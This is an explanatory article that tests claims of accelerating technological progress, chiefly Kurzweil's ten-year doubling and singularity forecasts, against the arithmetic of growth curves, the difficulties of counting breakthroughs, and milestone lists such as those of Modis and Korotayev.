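# Is technological progress accelerating? How breakthroughs in history are counted, and what the counts can predict

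## The claim of accelerating progress and the arithmetic behind it

Accelerating technological progress is the idea that important inventions and discoveries arrive faster as history goes on. Victorian writers argued about it, and forecasters have taken it up again since about 2000. Historians, economists and futurists have looked for evidence in different measures: turning points across the whole of history, inventions per year or per inhabitant, patents, the speed and price of machines, and economic growth. They reach different answers, largely because they have never agreed on a unit of progress.

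The best-known version of the claim comes from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he says that the nineteenth century brought more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more than the whole of the nineteenth. He says the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the "paradigm shift rate", now doubles about every ten years. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the world's rate of progress around the year 2000. On the same scale he gives the twentieth century only about 25 years, because progress was slower for most of the century. The ratio is 800, which he rounds to "almost a thousand times".

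Kurzweil supports the claim with a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that get closer together toward the present. He attributes this to feedback, in which people use the tools from one round of invention to make the next, so the next round takes less time. He has repeated the numbers for years with small changes. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, lowers the estimate of the twentieth century's progress from 25 years' worth to about twenty and raises the ratio to a full thousand.

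### Earlier versions

A century before Kurzweil, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace tried to measure progress by counting breakthroughs. His book *The Wonderful Century* (1898) listed 24 great inventions and discoveries of the nineteenth century, including railways, anaesthetics and the theory of evolution, against 15 for all earlier ages combined. He admitted that another judge might lengthen or shorten either list. His counts also did not rise steadily, since he credited the eighteenth century with only about half as many great advances as the seventeenth. A critical review in the Saturday Review, also titled *The Wonderful Century* (1898), added fire-making, clothes, houses, ships, the wheel, the domestication of animals and other advances to the older list, bringing it to 25, one more than Wallace's total for the nineteenth century.

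The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal output, which he could look up. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the usable power from the world's coal had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. As a check, he started with an ocean steamer of 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halved the figure for each earlier decade, which gave a believable 234 horsepower for 1835. He had no data for the centuries before 1800, so he assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. He thought the forces at human command had grown "a thousand times or more" since 1800, and he expected Americans in the year 2000 to control unlimited power.

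The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's, and it gives no rate or date. Kurzweil reads it as a statement that progress is exponential, which is more than Ulam reported and fits the word "singularity" rather badly, as the arithmetic below shows.

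### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose technology had a measurable level. The rate of progress would be how much that level rises each year, and acceleration would be an increase in that rate. Growth can follow several patterns that look alike at first and then diverge, as in this example, where all three columns start at 100 and gain 25 in the first decade.

| Year | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
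|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 20 | 150 | 156 | 167 |
| 30 | 175 | 195 | 250 |
| 40 | 200 | 244 | 500 |
| 50 | 225 | 305 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount every decade, here 25, so there is no acceleration. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every decade, here 25 percent, so the doubling time stays at about 31 years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the level (25 percent in the first decade, then 33, 50 and 100), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then about 6). These doubling times add up to 50 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 50. If L is the level, exponential growth means dL/dt = gL and hyperbolic growth means dL/dt = kL².

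A singularity in the mathematical sense therefore belongs in the hyperbolic column, because an exponential curve never has one, however steep it gets. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates in his own "Singularity" stay finite and only look infinite to the people living through it.

The exponential column also shows why people who agree on the facts can still disagree over the word "acceleration". The amounts added per decade are 25, 31, 39, 49 and 61, so progress speeds up in absolute terms while the percentage increase stays the same. If output grows by 2 percent a year for a century, an economist can correctly call the growth steady because the percentage is constant, and Kurzweil can correctly call it acceleration because the yearly additions get larger. Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade means growth of about 7 percent a year, and that percentage doesn't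 have to rise for the claim to be true.

### What a ten-year doubling adds up to

The following sums are not Kurzweil's. They take his stated figures and work out what follows. Let the rate of progress in 2000 be 1, and let it double every T years. Adding up the rate over each century then gives:

- twentieth century: (T / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−100/T)) years of progress
- twenty-first century: (T / ln 2) × (2^(100/T) − 1) years of progress
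- ratio of the two: 2^(100/T)

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.2% | 14.4 years | about 14,800 years | 1,024 |
| 17.7 years | 4.0% | 25 years | about 1,260 years | 50 |
| 25 years | 2.8% | 34 years | about 540 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 54 years | about 216 years | 4 |

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, it doubles ten times in a century, so each century brings 1,024 times as much change as the one before. That ratio applies to the twentieth century compared with the nineteenth, and equally to the nineteenth compared with the eighteenth. The claim of "a thousand times more change" restates the ten-year doubling time and adds no further evidence.

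Kurzweil's totals are somewhat higher than the smooth sum, apparently because he credits each whole decade with the rate reached at its end. The 2000s count as ten years at double speed, the 2010s as ten years at four times, and so on. This method gives 20,460 years of progress for the twenty-first century and 20 for the twentieth, which are the figures in his 2005 book. It also reproduces his remark that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years (20 + 40 + 40 = 100), where a smooth curve needs 30. It fits the talk summarised in Kurzweil (2005), *Kurzweil's Law*, which put the next ninety years at 10,000 years of change and the next hundred at 20,000. The method inflates both centuries by about 39 percent, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

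A bigger problem is that neither method, using a ten-year doubling, produces the 25 years of progress that the 2001 essay assigns to the twentieth century. For the century to hold 25 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the rate must have doubled about every 18 years on average, as in the second row of the table. If that pace continued, the twenty-first century would bring about 50 times as much progress as the twentieth. That would still be extraordinary, but it is a twentieth of Kurzweil's thousandfold figure, which therefore requires the doubling time to shrink.

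Kurzweil does say in the 2001 essay that "the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially", but this is hard to reconcile with his figures. If the doubling time shrank through the twentieth century to ten years in 2000 and kept shrinking in the same way, the total for the twenty-first century would be far more than his 20,000. His figures are consistent only if the doubling time shrank before 2000 and then almost stopped shrinking.

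A single curve can yield both 25 and 20,000 if we drop the ten-year doubling in 2000 and let the growth rate itself rise by a fixed percentage each year. Its doubling time is about 36 years in 1900, 15 years in 2000 and 6 years in 2100. But on this curve, 1900–1920 has only about half as much progress as the nineteenth century, so the comparison between those two periods fails. With a constant doubling time, that comparison works only if the doubling time is about twenty years or less, while the one between the nineteenth century and the nine before it holds for any doubling time under a century. The figures are probably best read as rough illustrations by someone who was confident about the general shape of the curve.

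Kurzweil does offer a reason why growth might speed up, using a simple model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. The model assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending on computation, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = cNW. The growth rate of knowledge is then cN, which itself rises exponentially. He calls this "double exponential" growth. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

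The solution he prints contains a slip. It raises a constant to a power proportional to t, then raises the result to another power proportional to t. This gives a constant raised to a multiple of t², so the growth rate rises linearly. The slip matters little, because the correct solution of his equations does have the property he wants. The model's scope is a bigger problem, because V and W describe computers and no term in the equations stands for medicine, transport, energy or farming. Also, spending on computers can outgrow the economy only until it makes up a large part of the economy.

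### The "How Much Progress?" objection

In October 2002 the journalist Dan Gillmor reported on a talk that Kurzweil gave at the PopTech conference, and Shelton (2002), in *Ray Kurzweil*, repeated the figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century. *How Much Progress?*, a short reply on a blog that Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy now hosts, said the figure had sounded plausible at first, then calculated what it implied. Progress would have to grow by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. At that rate, people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as they had from a million years BC to 1992. The post rejected this as impossible under any reasonable definition of progress.

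The reasoning is correct if the doubling time is constant. With a doubling time of ten years, if the latest decade counts as 1, the decade before it counts as a half, the one before that as a quarter, and all the earlier decades together add up to 1. All earlier progress, including agriculture, writing, the steam engine, electric power and penicillin, would then count as much as the ten years that brought the web browser and the mobile phone into wide use.

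Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, which would give the recent past less weight. His 25-year figure implies a doubling time of 18 years, and at that rate the 1990s account for about a third of all progress up to 2000 instead of half, still a large share for one decade. But this reply gives up the ten-year doubling for the past, so the record no longer supports a ten-year doubling for the future. Anyone who defends the thousandfold forecast would have to explain why the doubling time shortened around 2000, rather than just extend the earlier trend.

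Two years earlier, Fehlinger (2000) had raised the same difficulty in a different way in *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a post to a mailing list. He fitted an exponential curve to Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress and found that the world would make only about 500 years' worth by 2050, and more than half of the total in the 2090s. He then extended the curve into the past. If the world will make 237 years of progress at the 2000 rate between 2000 and 2040, it must also have made 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate between 1960 and 2000. Fehlinger remembered those forty years, and they had not felt like that to him. He also recalled a 1956 novel by Robert Heinlein in which household robots appear around 1970. According to the curve, the world had made over three centuries of progress at the 1956 rate by 2000, but it still had no such robots. He suggested that expectations may also grow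 exponentially, in which case the "linear view" that Kurzweil criticizes people for holding may be the better guide to how much the future will impress them.

This shows how little a "year of progress" means until someone ties it to something people can observe. It does not refute the curve, because a novelist's guess about robots is weak evidence about the rate of invention, and memory is unreliable.

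A steady doubling in the rate of progress never makes progress infinite by a fixed date, so a further objection to the 2005 chapter fails. According to the chapter, the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, by 2014, and the same again in the next seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess assumed that the intervals would keep halving and argued that the sequence soon becomes absurd. If they did keep halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But that is hyperbolic growth. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit.

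### What "progress" would have to mean

The CITP post had to guess what Kurzweil was measuring, and settled on something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being. A century could easily do well on one of these and badly on another. *Measuring technological progress; a primer* (2005), a researcher's blog post, said that Kurzweil's idea had "non-falsifiable overtones" and proposed instead measuring the energy that an average person releases in a year, through engines, electricity and the like. This measure is clearly defined, so anyone can look the number up and check whether it has doubled on schedule. But, as the post acknowledges, it ignores efficiency, so halving the fuel that a car burns would lower the score even though the technology had improved.

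Any candidate measure of progress also needs a scale on which "twice as much" makes sense, and the choice of unit can determine the answer in advance. Kurzweil's best data are on computing. By his figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. Each decade's gain in calculations per second is far larger than all earlier gains combined, but the number of doublings per year rose only threefold over most of a century, from a third to one. Mathematics can't determine which count measures the amount of progress, because that depends on what the extra calculations are worth to people in medicine, work, science and daily life.

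Life expectancy is closer to what people care about, and Kurzweil cites it himself. In *The Singularity*, an interview with the website Edge, he said that life expectancy rose by a few weeks per year in the nineteenth century and by over a hundred days per year at the time of the interview. If those numbers are right, the rate of improvement rose perhaps fivefold, whereas doubling every ten years over the same period would have raised it about a thousandfold.

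The claim becomes testable once its defender chooses a quantity, and a rule for counting it that is the same for 1800 as for 2000, before seeing which quantity gives the steepest line. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the amount added in 2025 should be about 5.7 times the amount added in 2000. If it doubles every 18 years, as Kurzweil's own account of the twentieth century implies, the amount added in 2025 should be about 2.7 times as large. If progress is linear, the two amounts should be the same.

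## What counts as a breakthrough

Wallace measured progress in the most direct way, by counting inventions and discoveries. But inventions have no natural unit to count. In *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity* (1962), Sanders reviewed the methods in use and judged none of them satisfactory, even as a crude measure. His example was the Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1949 list of the seven greatest inventions, which a count would weight equally: the discovery of seeds and plants, the control of fire, pottery, writing, standards of measurement, the germ theory of disease, and tinned food.

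### Discovery, invention, innovation and diffusion

Anyone who counts breakthroughs by year has to decide which year each one belongs to. A discovery is the finding of something that already existed, such as a mould that kills bacteria. An invention is a new device, substance or process that works. Economists use "innovation" for an invention's first commercial use, and "diffusion" for its spread among the people who could use it. Penicillin went through all four stages. Its dates below come from the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

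| Stage | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Alexander Fleming notices that bacteria have not grown near a mould | September 1928 |
| Discovery | Fleming publishes his findings | June 1929 |
| Invention | Howard Florey's team at Oxford protects mice from infection | 1940 |
| Invention | The Oxford team treats its first patient | February 1941 |
| Innovation | Pfizer opens the first commercial plant for large-scale production in deep tanks | March 1944 |
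| Diffusion | American pharmacies start selling the drug | March 1945 |
| Diffusion | The drug goes on sale to the British public | June 1946 |
| Diffusion | American output reaches 80 times its 1944 level | 1949 |

Penicillin is a breakthrough of the 1920s on a list of discoveries and of the 1940s on a list of medicines. Most histories of the drug begin with Fleming in 1928, but they may end with Florey's first patients in 1941 or with the chemist John Sheehan's synthesis of the drug in 1957, according to Mailer and Mason's *Penicillin*.

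The choice of date hardly matters for one drug, but it can change the result for a whole list. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) dated the invention and first commercial use of 35 products and processes, which he picked for convenience. The gap ranged from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 years for the fluorescent lamp, with a median of eight years. Sorted by date of invention, eight entries belong to the 1800s and 22 to the 1900s. Sorted by first commercial use, only the wireless telegraph is left in the 1800s, and the 1900s have 29. The twentieth century's lead over the nineteenth grows from about 3:1 to 29:1.

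If every invention took equally long to reach the market, using launch dates instead of invention dates would shift the whole series without changing the trend. But suppose someone makes an invention every ten years, and the first takes 50 years to reach the market, the second 45 and the third 40. The products then launch five years apart, so a list of launches would show twice the rate of progress that a list of inventions would, although only the delays had changed.

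Sanders made a related objection to the sociologist Hornell Hart, who used speed records and life expectancy as evidence that technology was accelerating. In Hart's figures, life expectancy rose by 1.9 years per decade between 1840 and 1910 and by 3.9 years per decade between 1940 and 1955. But a new medicine raises average life expectancy only once many people receive it, and diet, hygiene and the organisation of medical care also affect the average. Sanders wanted to measure the "conceptual jump" between what people knew before and the new thing, but he thought we might never have a way to do so.

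### One computer or fifty

A list of breakthroughs can count the computer as one entry or split it into fifty, such as the stored program, the transistor, the compiler, the integrated circuit, the hard disk and the microprocessor. Biologists who classify species call these two habits lumping and splitting. Either works if the list maker applies it consistently. But suppose a list has 20 entries for the nineteenth century and 20 for the twentieth, including the computer. Splitting only the computer into fifty entries raises the twentieth-century total to 69, and progress seems to have more than tripled.

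Developments in the distant past are easy to group into one breakthrough because so little detail survives. Agriculture often gets a single entry, although people independently domesticated wheat in south-west Asia, rice in China and maize in Mexico. Recent technology is recorded in more detail, so it's tempting to divide it into more entries.

Even careful researchers studying the same period count inventions differently. Enos listed the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain as two inventions, while Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, counted them as one. Enos also made four entries for continuous cracking, a way of turning heavy oil into petrol without stopping to clean the equipment, although he called them "quite similar in nature". He thought later improvements to the refining processes had done as much to cut costs and expand output as the processes themselves,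 but most lists of breakthroughs would leave those improvements out.

Inventors sometimes have a financial reason to split one invention into several patents. Sanders repeats a story from the economist Rupert Maclaurin about the early telephone industry, which paid inventors according to how many patents they obtained in a year. They responded by dividing their inventions into as many patents as they could. Narrow patents were hard to defend in court, so the telephone company switched to bonuses for outstanding work. The change would have lowered the patent count regardless of how much people were inventing.

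### Simultaneous invention

Whittle and von Ohain worked independently, and such cases are common among famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray got to the patent office. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including sunspots, which four observers discovered in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas took this as evidence that inventions come once existing knowledge is sufficient for them. The observation wasn't new. According to Merton (1963), scientists, historians, lawyers and many others had repeatedly drawn attention to it for a century and a half.

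A list of examples doesn't show how common independent discovery is. Sanders objected that a few hundred duplicates among millions of inventions were poor evidence that inventions are inevitable. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed later studies and estimated that about 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers report a discovery that another team made independently. His estimate for American patent applications was only about 0.02 percent. By contrast, Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says that almost all significant new technologies have two or more inventors. Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found several serious attempts or workable earlier descriptions for 105 of them. In 72 cases at least two inventors succeeded or came close.

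These figures can be reconciled because important problems attract more people. Clancy cites a study of protein structures in which the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Breakthroughs are important inventions by definition, so the high rates are the relevant ones for counting them.

So we need to say whether a count is of inventions or of inventors. If we credited just one extra inventor for each of Potter's 72 cases, his 190 inventions would give a count of 262 inventors. The gap could be larger, since a few discoveries have many independent discoverers. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found that such cases follow a power law, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest.

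Counting inventors would create a false trend only if simultaneous invention became more or less common over time. Potter saw little change between 1800 and 1970, though cases of two inventors succeeding independently may have become somewhat rarer in the twentieth century. If so, counting inventors would overstate the nineteenth century's output relative to the twentieth's. Sanders expected that a sharp rise in inventive effort would lead more people to have the same idea, so the number of inventors would grow faster than the number of inventions.

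Institutions also treat duplicate discoveries differently. An article from INSEAD Knowledge notes that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery, while the patent system rewards only one. Automatic methods can miss shared discoveries. On 11 November 1974, for example, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) found that a standard citation index, meant to identify papers that change a field's direction, had overlooked papers from this and other shared discoveries.

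### How high to set the bar

Every list also has a threshold of importance, and nobody can measure importance well enough to keep the threshold steady. Suppose that we could, and that importance followed a power law with an exponent of 1. The number of inventions above a given level would then be inversely proportional to that level:

| Importance of at least | Inventions per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
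| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 |

Suppose this table describes both the nineteenth and the twentieth century exactly, so that nothing accelerated. A list maker who requires an importance of at least 20 for nineteenth-century inventions but only 10 for twentieth-century ones will count 50 in the nineteenth century and 100 in the twentieth. Progress will seem to have doubled because the list maker halved the threshold for the later century.

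A more selective list has the same problem. If the bar is 200 for the earlier century and 100 for the later one, instead of 20 and 10, the counts drop to 5 and 10, and the later century still has twice as many. The size of the error depends on the exponent. If the exponent is a, lowering the bar by a factor of k multiplies the count by k^a, so halving the bar raises the count by 41 percent when a is 1/2 and quadruples it when a is 2. Nobody can find the right exponent for breakthroughs without a scale of importance, which doesn't exist.

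Growing leniency alone could produce Kurzweil's ten-year doubling only if the list maker halved the standard for inclusion every decade, becoming 1,024 times as lenient over a century. That is hard to believe of a list that covers one or two centuries, but less so of one that covers all of history, where tinned food can appear alongside the control of fire.

The standard for counting an invention as a breakthrough can also rise over time. A list maker who picks the ten best inventions of every decade will count ten per decade, however many there were to choose from. Something like this may explain a pattern that the sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan described in a comment printed with Sanders's paper. He said that lists of "important inventions" showed virtually no progress between 1880 and 1955. He took this as proof that the lists were useless as a measure, since American technical publications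 had multiplied over the same years. But publications can multiply without breakthroughs doing so, and we can't tell from his figures which of the two measures was misleading.

### Recency bias and recognition lag

The computer scientist Peter Turney believes that both biological and cultural evolution are speeding up. But in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (1999), he conceded that this is difficult to verify objectively, because we have better records of the recent past, there are now more people to innovate, and we lack an objective threshold for which innovations to count.

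Better records and a loose threshold both contribute to recency bias, the tendency of list makers to include more events from times close to their own. Population growth can also raise the count, but the extra inventions are real. If twice as many people make twice as many inventions, each inventor is no more productive than before.

Recognition lag, the time it takes to see that an invention is important, works against recency bias. Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned treating patients only in passing, and according to a University of Oxford case study, his discovery of penicillin attracted little attention for a decade. A list of breakthroughs compiled in 1935 would probably have omitted it. Potter limited his study to 1800–1970 with both problems in mind. He expected gaps in the earlier records and thought historians might not yet have covered the later inventions.

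Together, the two errors can make a steady rate look like a long acceleration followed by a collapse. Suppose there were 20 breakthroughs in every decade since 1800. Records survive for only half of those from the first decade but for all of those since 1950, and historians have so far recognised only eight from the 2010s. The list will then show ten breakthroughs in the first decade, 20 per decade in the late twentieth century and eight in the 2010s.

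On a short list of turning points, recency bias probably has a larger effect than delayed recognition, because a delay of a few decades affects only the last entry or two, while poor records affect nearly the whole span. A timeline's layout can add to the bias. The timeline in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) starts with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, in a spiral with 200,000 years to each turn. It switches to a wider scale for the last 12,000 years and a still wider one from 1800, because on an even scale almost everything would crowd into one corner. The wider scales also leave room for recent inventions so minor that nobody would look for their equivalents in the spiral.

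In a chronology with thousands of entries, such as the one by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, better records probably push the count up through most of its span. The count for the last few decades is probably too low, because breakthroughs take time to be recognized. A downturn at the very end is therefore weak evidence of a real slowdown.

Officials log every patent at the time, so a raw patent count has little of either problem. Its weakness is that people's reasons for patenting change. Sanders noted that to make money from an invention, an individual inventor in the nineteenth century usually had to patent it and sell it, while many later corporations could simply use theirs. When researchers use later citations to identify important patents, recognition lag becomes the main problem, because new patents have had little time to be cited.

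Turney suggested measuring how quickly new technologies make old ones obsolete, instead of counting breakthroughs. This avoids having to set a threshold for what counts as a breakthrough, but it still requires deciding what counts as one technology. As he admitted, technologies don't form species, so it's hard to say when one has died out.

### What a count needs before it can show acceleration

A count meant to show acceleration needs a fixed unit. The list maker has to date every entry by the same kind of event, such as the discovery or the first sale, and has to split the steam engine into separate breakthroughs as finely as the computer.

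It also needs a fixed threshold, preferably written down in advance. Potter took his inventions from a Wikipedia timeline whose criterion is a "profound, global, and enduring" effect on history. That wording is the same for every period, but volunteer editors have to interpret it, and we can't tell whether they were as strict about 1950 as about 1810.

A count should state whether it measures output per year or per unit of effort, because the two can move in opposite directions. Gilfillan measured inventive output by the number of technical articles and books by Americans in the main abstract indexes, which grew 86-fold between 1880 and 1955. His measure of effort, which combined engineers, scientists and research staff, grew 226-fold. Output per year, the relevant figure for how fast the world changes, therefore doubled about every twelve years. Output per unit of effort, the relevant figure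 for whether invention is getting easier, fell by about 60 percent.

Sanders set several such measures of American invention side by side, and they disagreed badly:

| Measure | Trend in the United States |
|---|---|
| Engineers, scientists and research staff | doubled about every 10 years, 1880–1955 |
| Technical articles and books | doubled about every 12 years, 1880–1955 |
| Output per worker | grew about 3 percent a year, doubling every 23 years |
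| Patents | declined |
| Lists of important inventions | virtually no rise, 1880–1955 |

The first, second and last rows are Gilfillan's. Sanders said he could not tell with confidence which trend was closest to the truth, but his guess was that inventiveness had grown about as fast as output per worker.

Finally, the count has to stop early enough for people to have recognised what mattered, probably at least 25 years before the present. Of the 35 products in Enos's list, 31 reached the market within 25 years of their invention, but the list leaves out inventions that nobody had yet managed to sell, so it may understate the delay. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil claims, a count that stops 25 years ago leaves out over 80 percent of all progress to date. His claim would still be testable, because the decades before the cut-off should show the same doubling.

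## Milestone lists that span all of history

Kurzweil's main evidence for an acceleration throughout history is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, such as the first stone tools or the Industrial Revolution. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so the distance from ten years to a hundred is the same as the distance from one billion to ten billion. The points form a nearly straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades.

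The book has three versions of the chart. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) could not trace the data behind one of them. The version headed "Canonical Milestones" is easier to check because its dates come from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who published them in 2002 and 2003.

### How Modis made his list

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that only twelve of the fifteen timelines he had collected of the great turning points since the Big Bang were independent. Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" was the only one that covered the whole span with dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent a complete list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, made after seeing the others. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had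 posted online for his class.

These timelines gave him 302 entries. He sorted them into a histogram whose bins get wider further back in time, looked for clusters, and averaged the dates in each cluster to get 28 "canonical" milestones. Some of the averages look odd. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late, because it shares a cluster with the first primates. The 2012 list also puts agriculture at 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire at 11,000. Korotayev found the same date for agriculture in an earlier version, took it for a misprint, and used the opposite order. The swap doesn't affect the chart, because the chart uses only the dates.

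Because the bins widen further back in time, merging entries keeps milestones from bunching together on a logarithmic scale, whatever the original lists looked like. A cluster around 5,000 years ago can cover a thousand years of events, so the wheel, writing and the first empires become one milestone, while a cluster around 1950 covers only a few decades.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 2029

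The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who made a similar list of his own, found a clearer way to plot such data. He divided one by the number of years to the next milestone, which gives a rate in milestones per year. Korotayev did the same with Modis's dates and looked for the curve that fitted them best:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The R-squared, the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.999. For the best exponential curve it was only 0.28, according to the slides of an earlier talk by Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*.

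On this curve the rate doubles whenthe time left until 2029 halves. The rate rises from one milestone per thousand years in 29 CE to one per century in 1829 and one per decade around 2009. The doubling time shrinks from 1,000 years in 29 CE to 100 in 1829 and about 15 in 2000. This growth is hyperbolic, and the curve's rate becomes infinite in 2029. An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so it can't fit both the age of the dinosaurs and the twentieth century.

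Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev finds this strange, because a few pages after the chart Kurzweil draws a hyperbola to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity. The confusion may arise because each gap between milestones is roughly half as long as the one before, so the rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones but not with time.

Even at face value, the curve gives little support to a ten-year doubling time. On the curve, the rate of milestones in 2000 is 4.4 times the rate in 1900, whereas doubling every decade would have made it 1,024 times as high. Summed over each century, the rate comes to about 1.2 milestones in the nineteenth and 3.1 in the twentieth.

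### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

The blogger de Vries (2006), in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, showed that a common habit of list makers would produce the same pattern. Suppose a list maker wants to cover billions of years and also include recent events that readers care about. An ordinary timeline would squash all of human history into its last millimetre. List makers therefore usually choose a logarithmic timeline, with marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago and so on, and spread the events fairly evenly along it.

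Number the events backwards from the most recent, and let t(i) be the number of years between event i and the present. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale means that log t(i+1) − log t(i) is the same for every pair of neighbours.
2. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio, so t(i+1) / t(i) is also the same for every pair. Call this ratio r.
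3. The gap between the two events is t(i+1) − t(i), which equals (1 − 1/r) × t(i+1).

The gap between consecutive events is therefore always the same fraction of the time between the older event and the present. Such a list forms a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even if history never accelerated.

Korotayev's constant of about 2 describes the same spacing. If the rate is 2 divided by the time remaining, the gap is half the time remaining, so each milestone lies half as far from the end date as the one before. In general, if each milestone lies r times closer to the end date than the one before, the constant is r/(r − 1), which equals 2 when r is 2. The constant therefore depends on how densely the list maker filled the timeline, and Modis's list has about three milestones for every power of ten. It also depends on Korotayev's choice to assign each rate to the start of its gap. For a list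 that halves exactly, the constant would be 1.5 if he used the middle of the gap and 1 if he used the end.

De Vries thinks list makers space events this way because they see their own time as special. He suggests that someone living in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as we find in the twentieth. We reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but list radio, television, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately for the twentieth.

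When de Vries plotted Modis's gaps against time before the present on ordinary axes, a straight line gave an R-squared of only 0.7. Korotayev got 0.999 when testing nearly the same relationship on nearly the same dates. On ordinary axes, a few gaps of a billion years or more determine the result, whereas on logarithmic axes every gap counts equally and the curve's error is measured as a percentage of each gap.

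### Why the fit looks so close

Logarithmic axes make a high R-squared easy to get. The next milestone has to come before the end date, so the gap between two milestones can never be longer than the time remaining. A gap that takes up 90 percent of that time is less than four times as long as one that takes up 25 percent. The milestones in Korotayev's fit lie between 10 billion years and 79 years before 2029, a range of more than a hundred million to one, and a fourfold difference is barely visible on axes that cover that range.

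The R-squared means little here, because a list of random dates, which contains no information about history, also produces a high one. Suppose the list starts 10 billion years before the end date, and each new milestone is picked at random from anywhere in the time remaining, until less than a century is left. In natural logarithms, the random choice adds a variance of 1 to the length of the gaps, while the distances to the end date have a variance of about 32. The expected R-squared is therefore about 32/33, or 0.97.

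Modis's milestones do better than that because they are spaced more evenly than random ones, as we would expect after he merged neighbouring entries. Korotayev's curve is typically off by about 20 percent on the gap between milestones. Its largest error is on the gap between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, which is 1.65 million years on Modis's list and 1.07 million on the curve.

The fit provides even less evidence about the end date. Moving that date by thirty years changes the time since the beginning of agriculture by only 0.3 percent, so only the last few milestones affect the estimate. Refitting the curve to the same milestone dates with an end date of 2000 lowers the R-squared from 0.9989 to about 0.9986, and an end date of 2100 lowers it to about 0.998.

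### The end date moves with the list maker

In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum reviewed the book and complained that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't continue into the future. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that to extend a trend, one should plot it against ordinary calendar time and check that it is exponential.

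Kurzweil is right about the axis. If each gap between milestones is about half the time from the earlier milestone to the present, an event a month ago must be followed by another two weeks later, whatever year the chart is drawn. But his answer also means that the chart cannot predict when any future event will happen. The chart also fails his own test. When Korotayev plotted Modis's milestones against ordinary time, the exponential curve accounted for only 28 percent of the variation.

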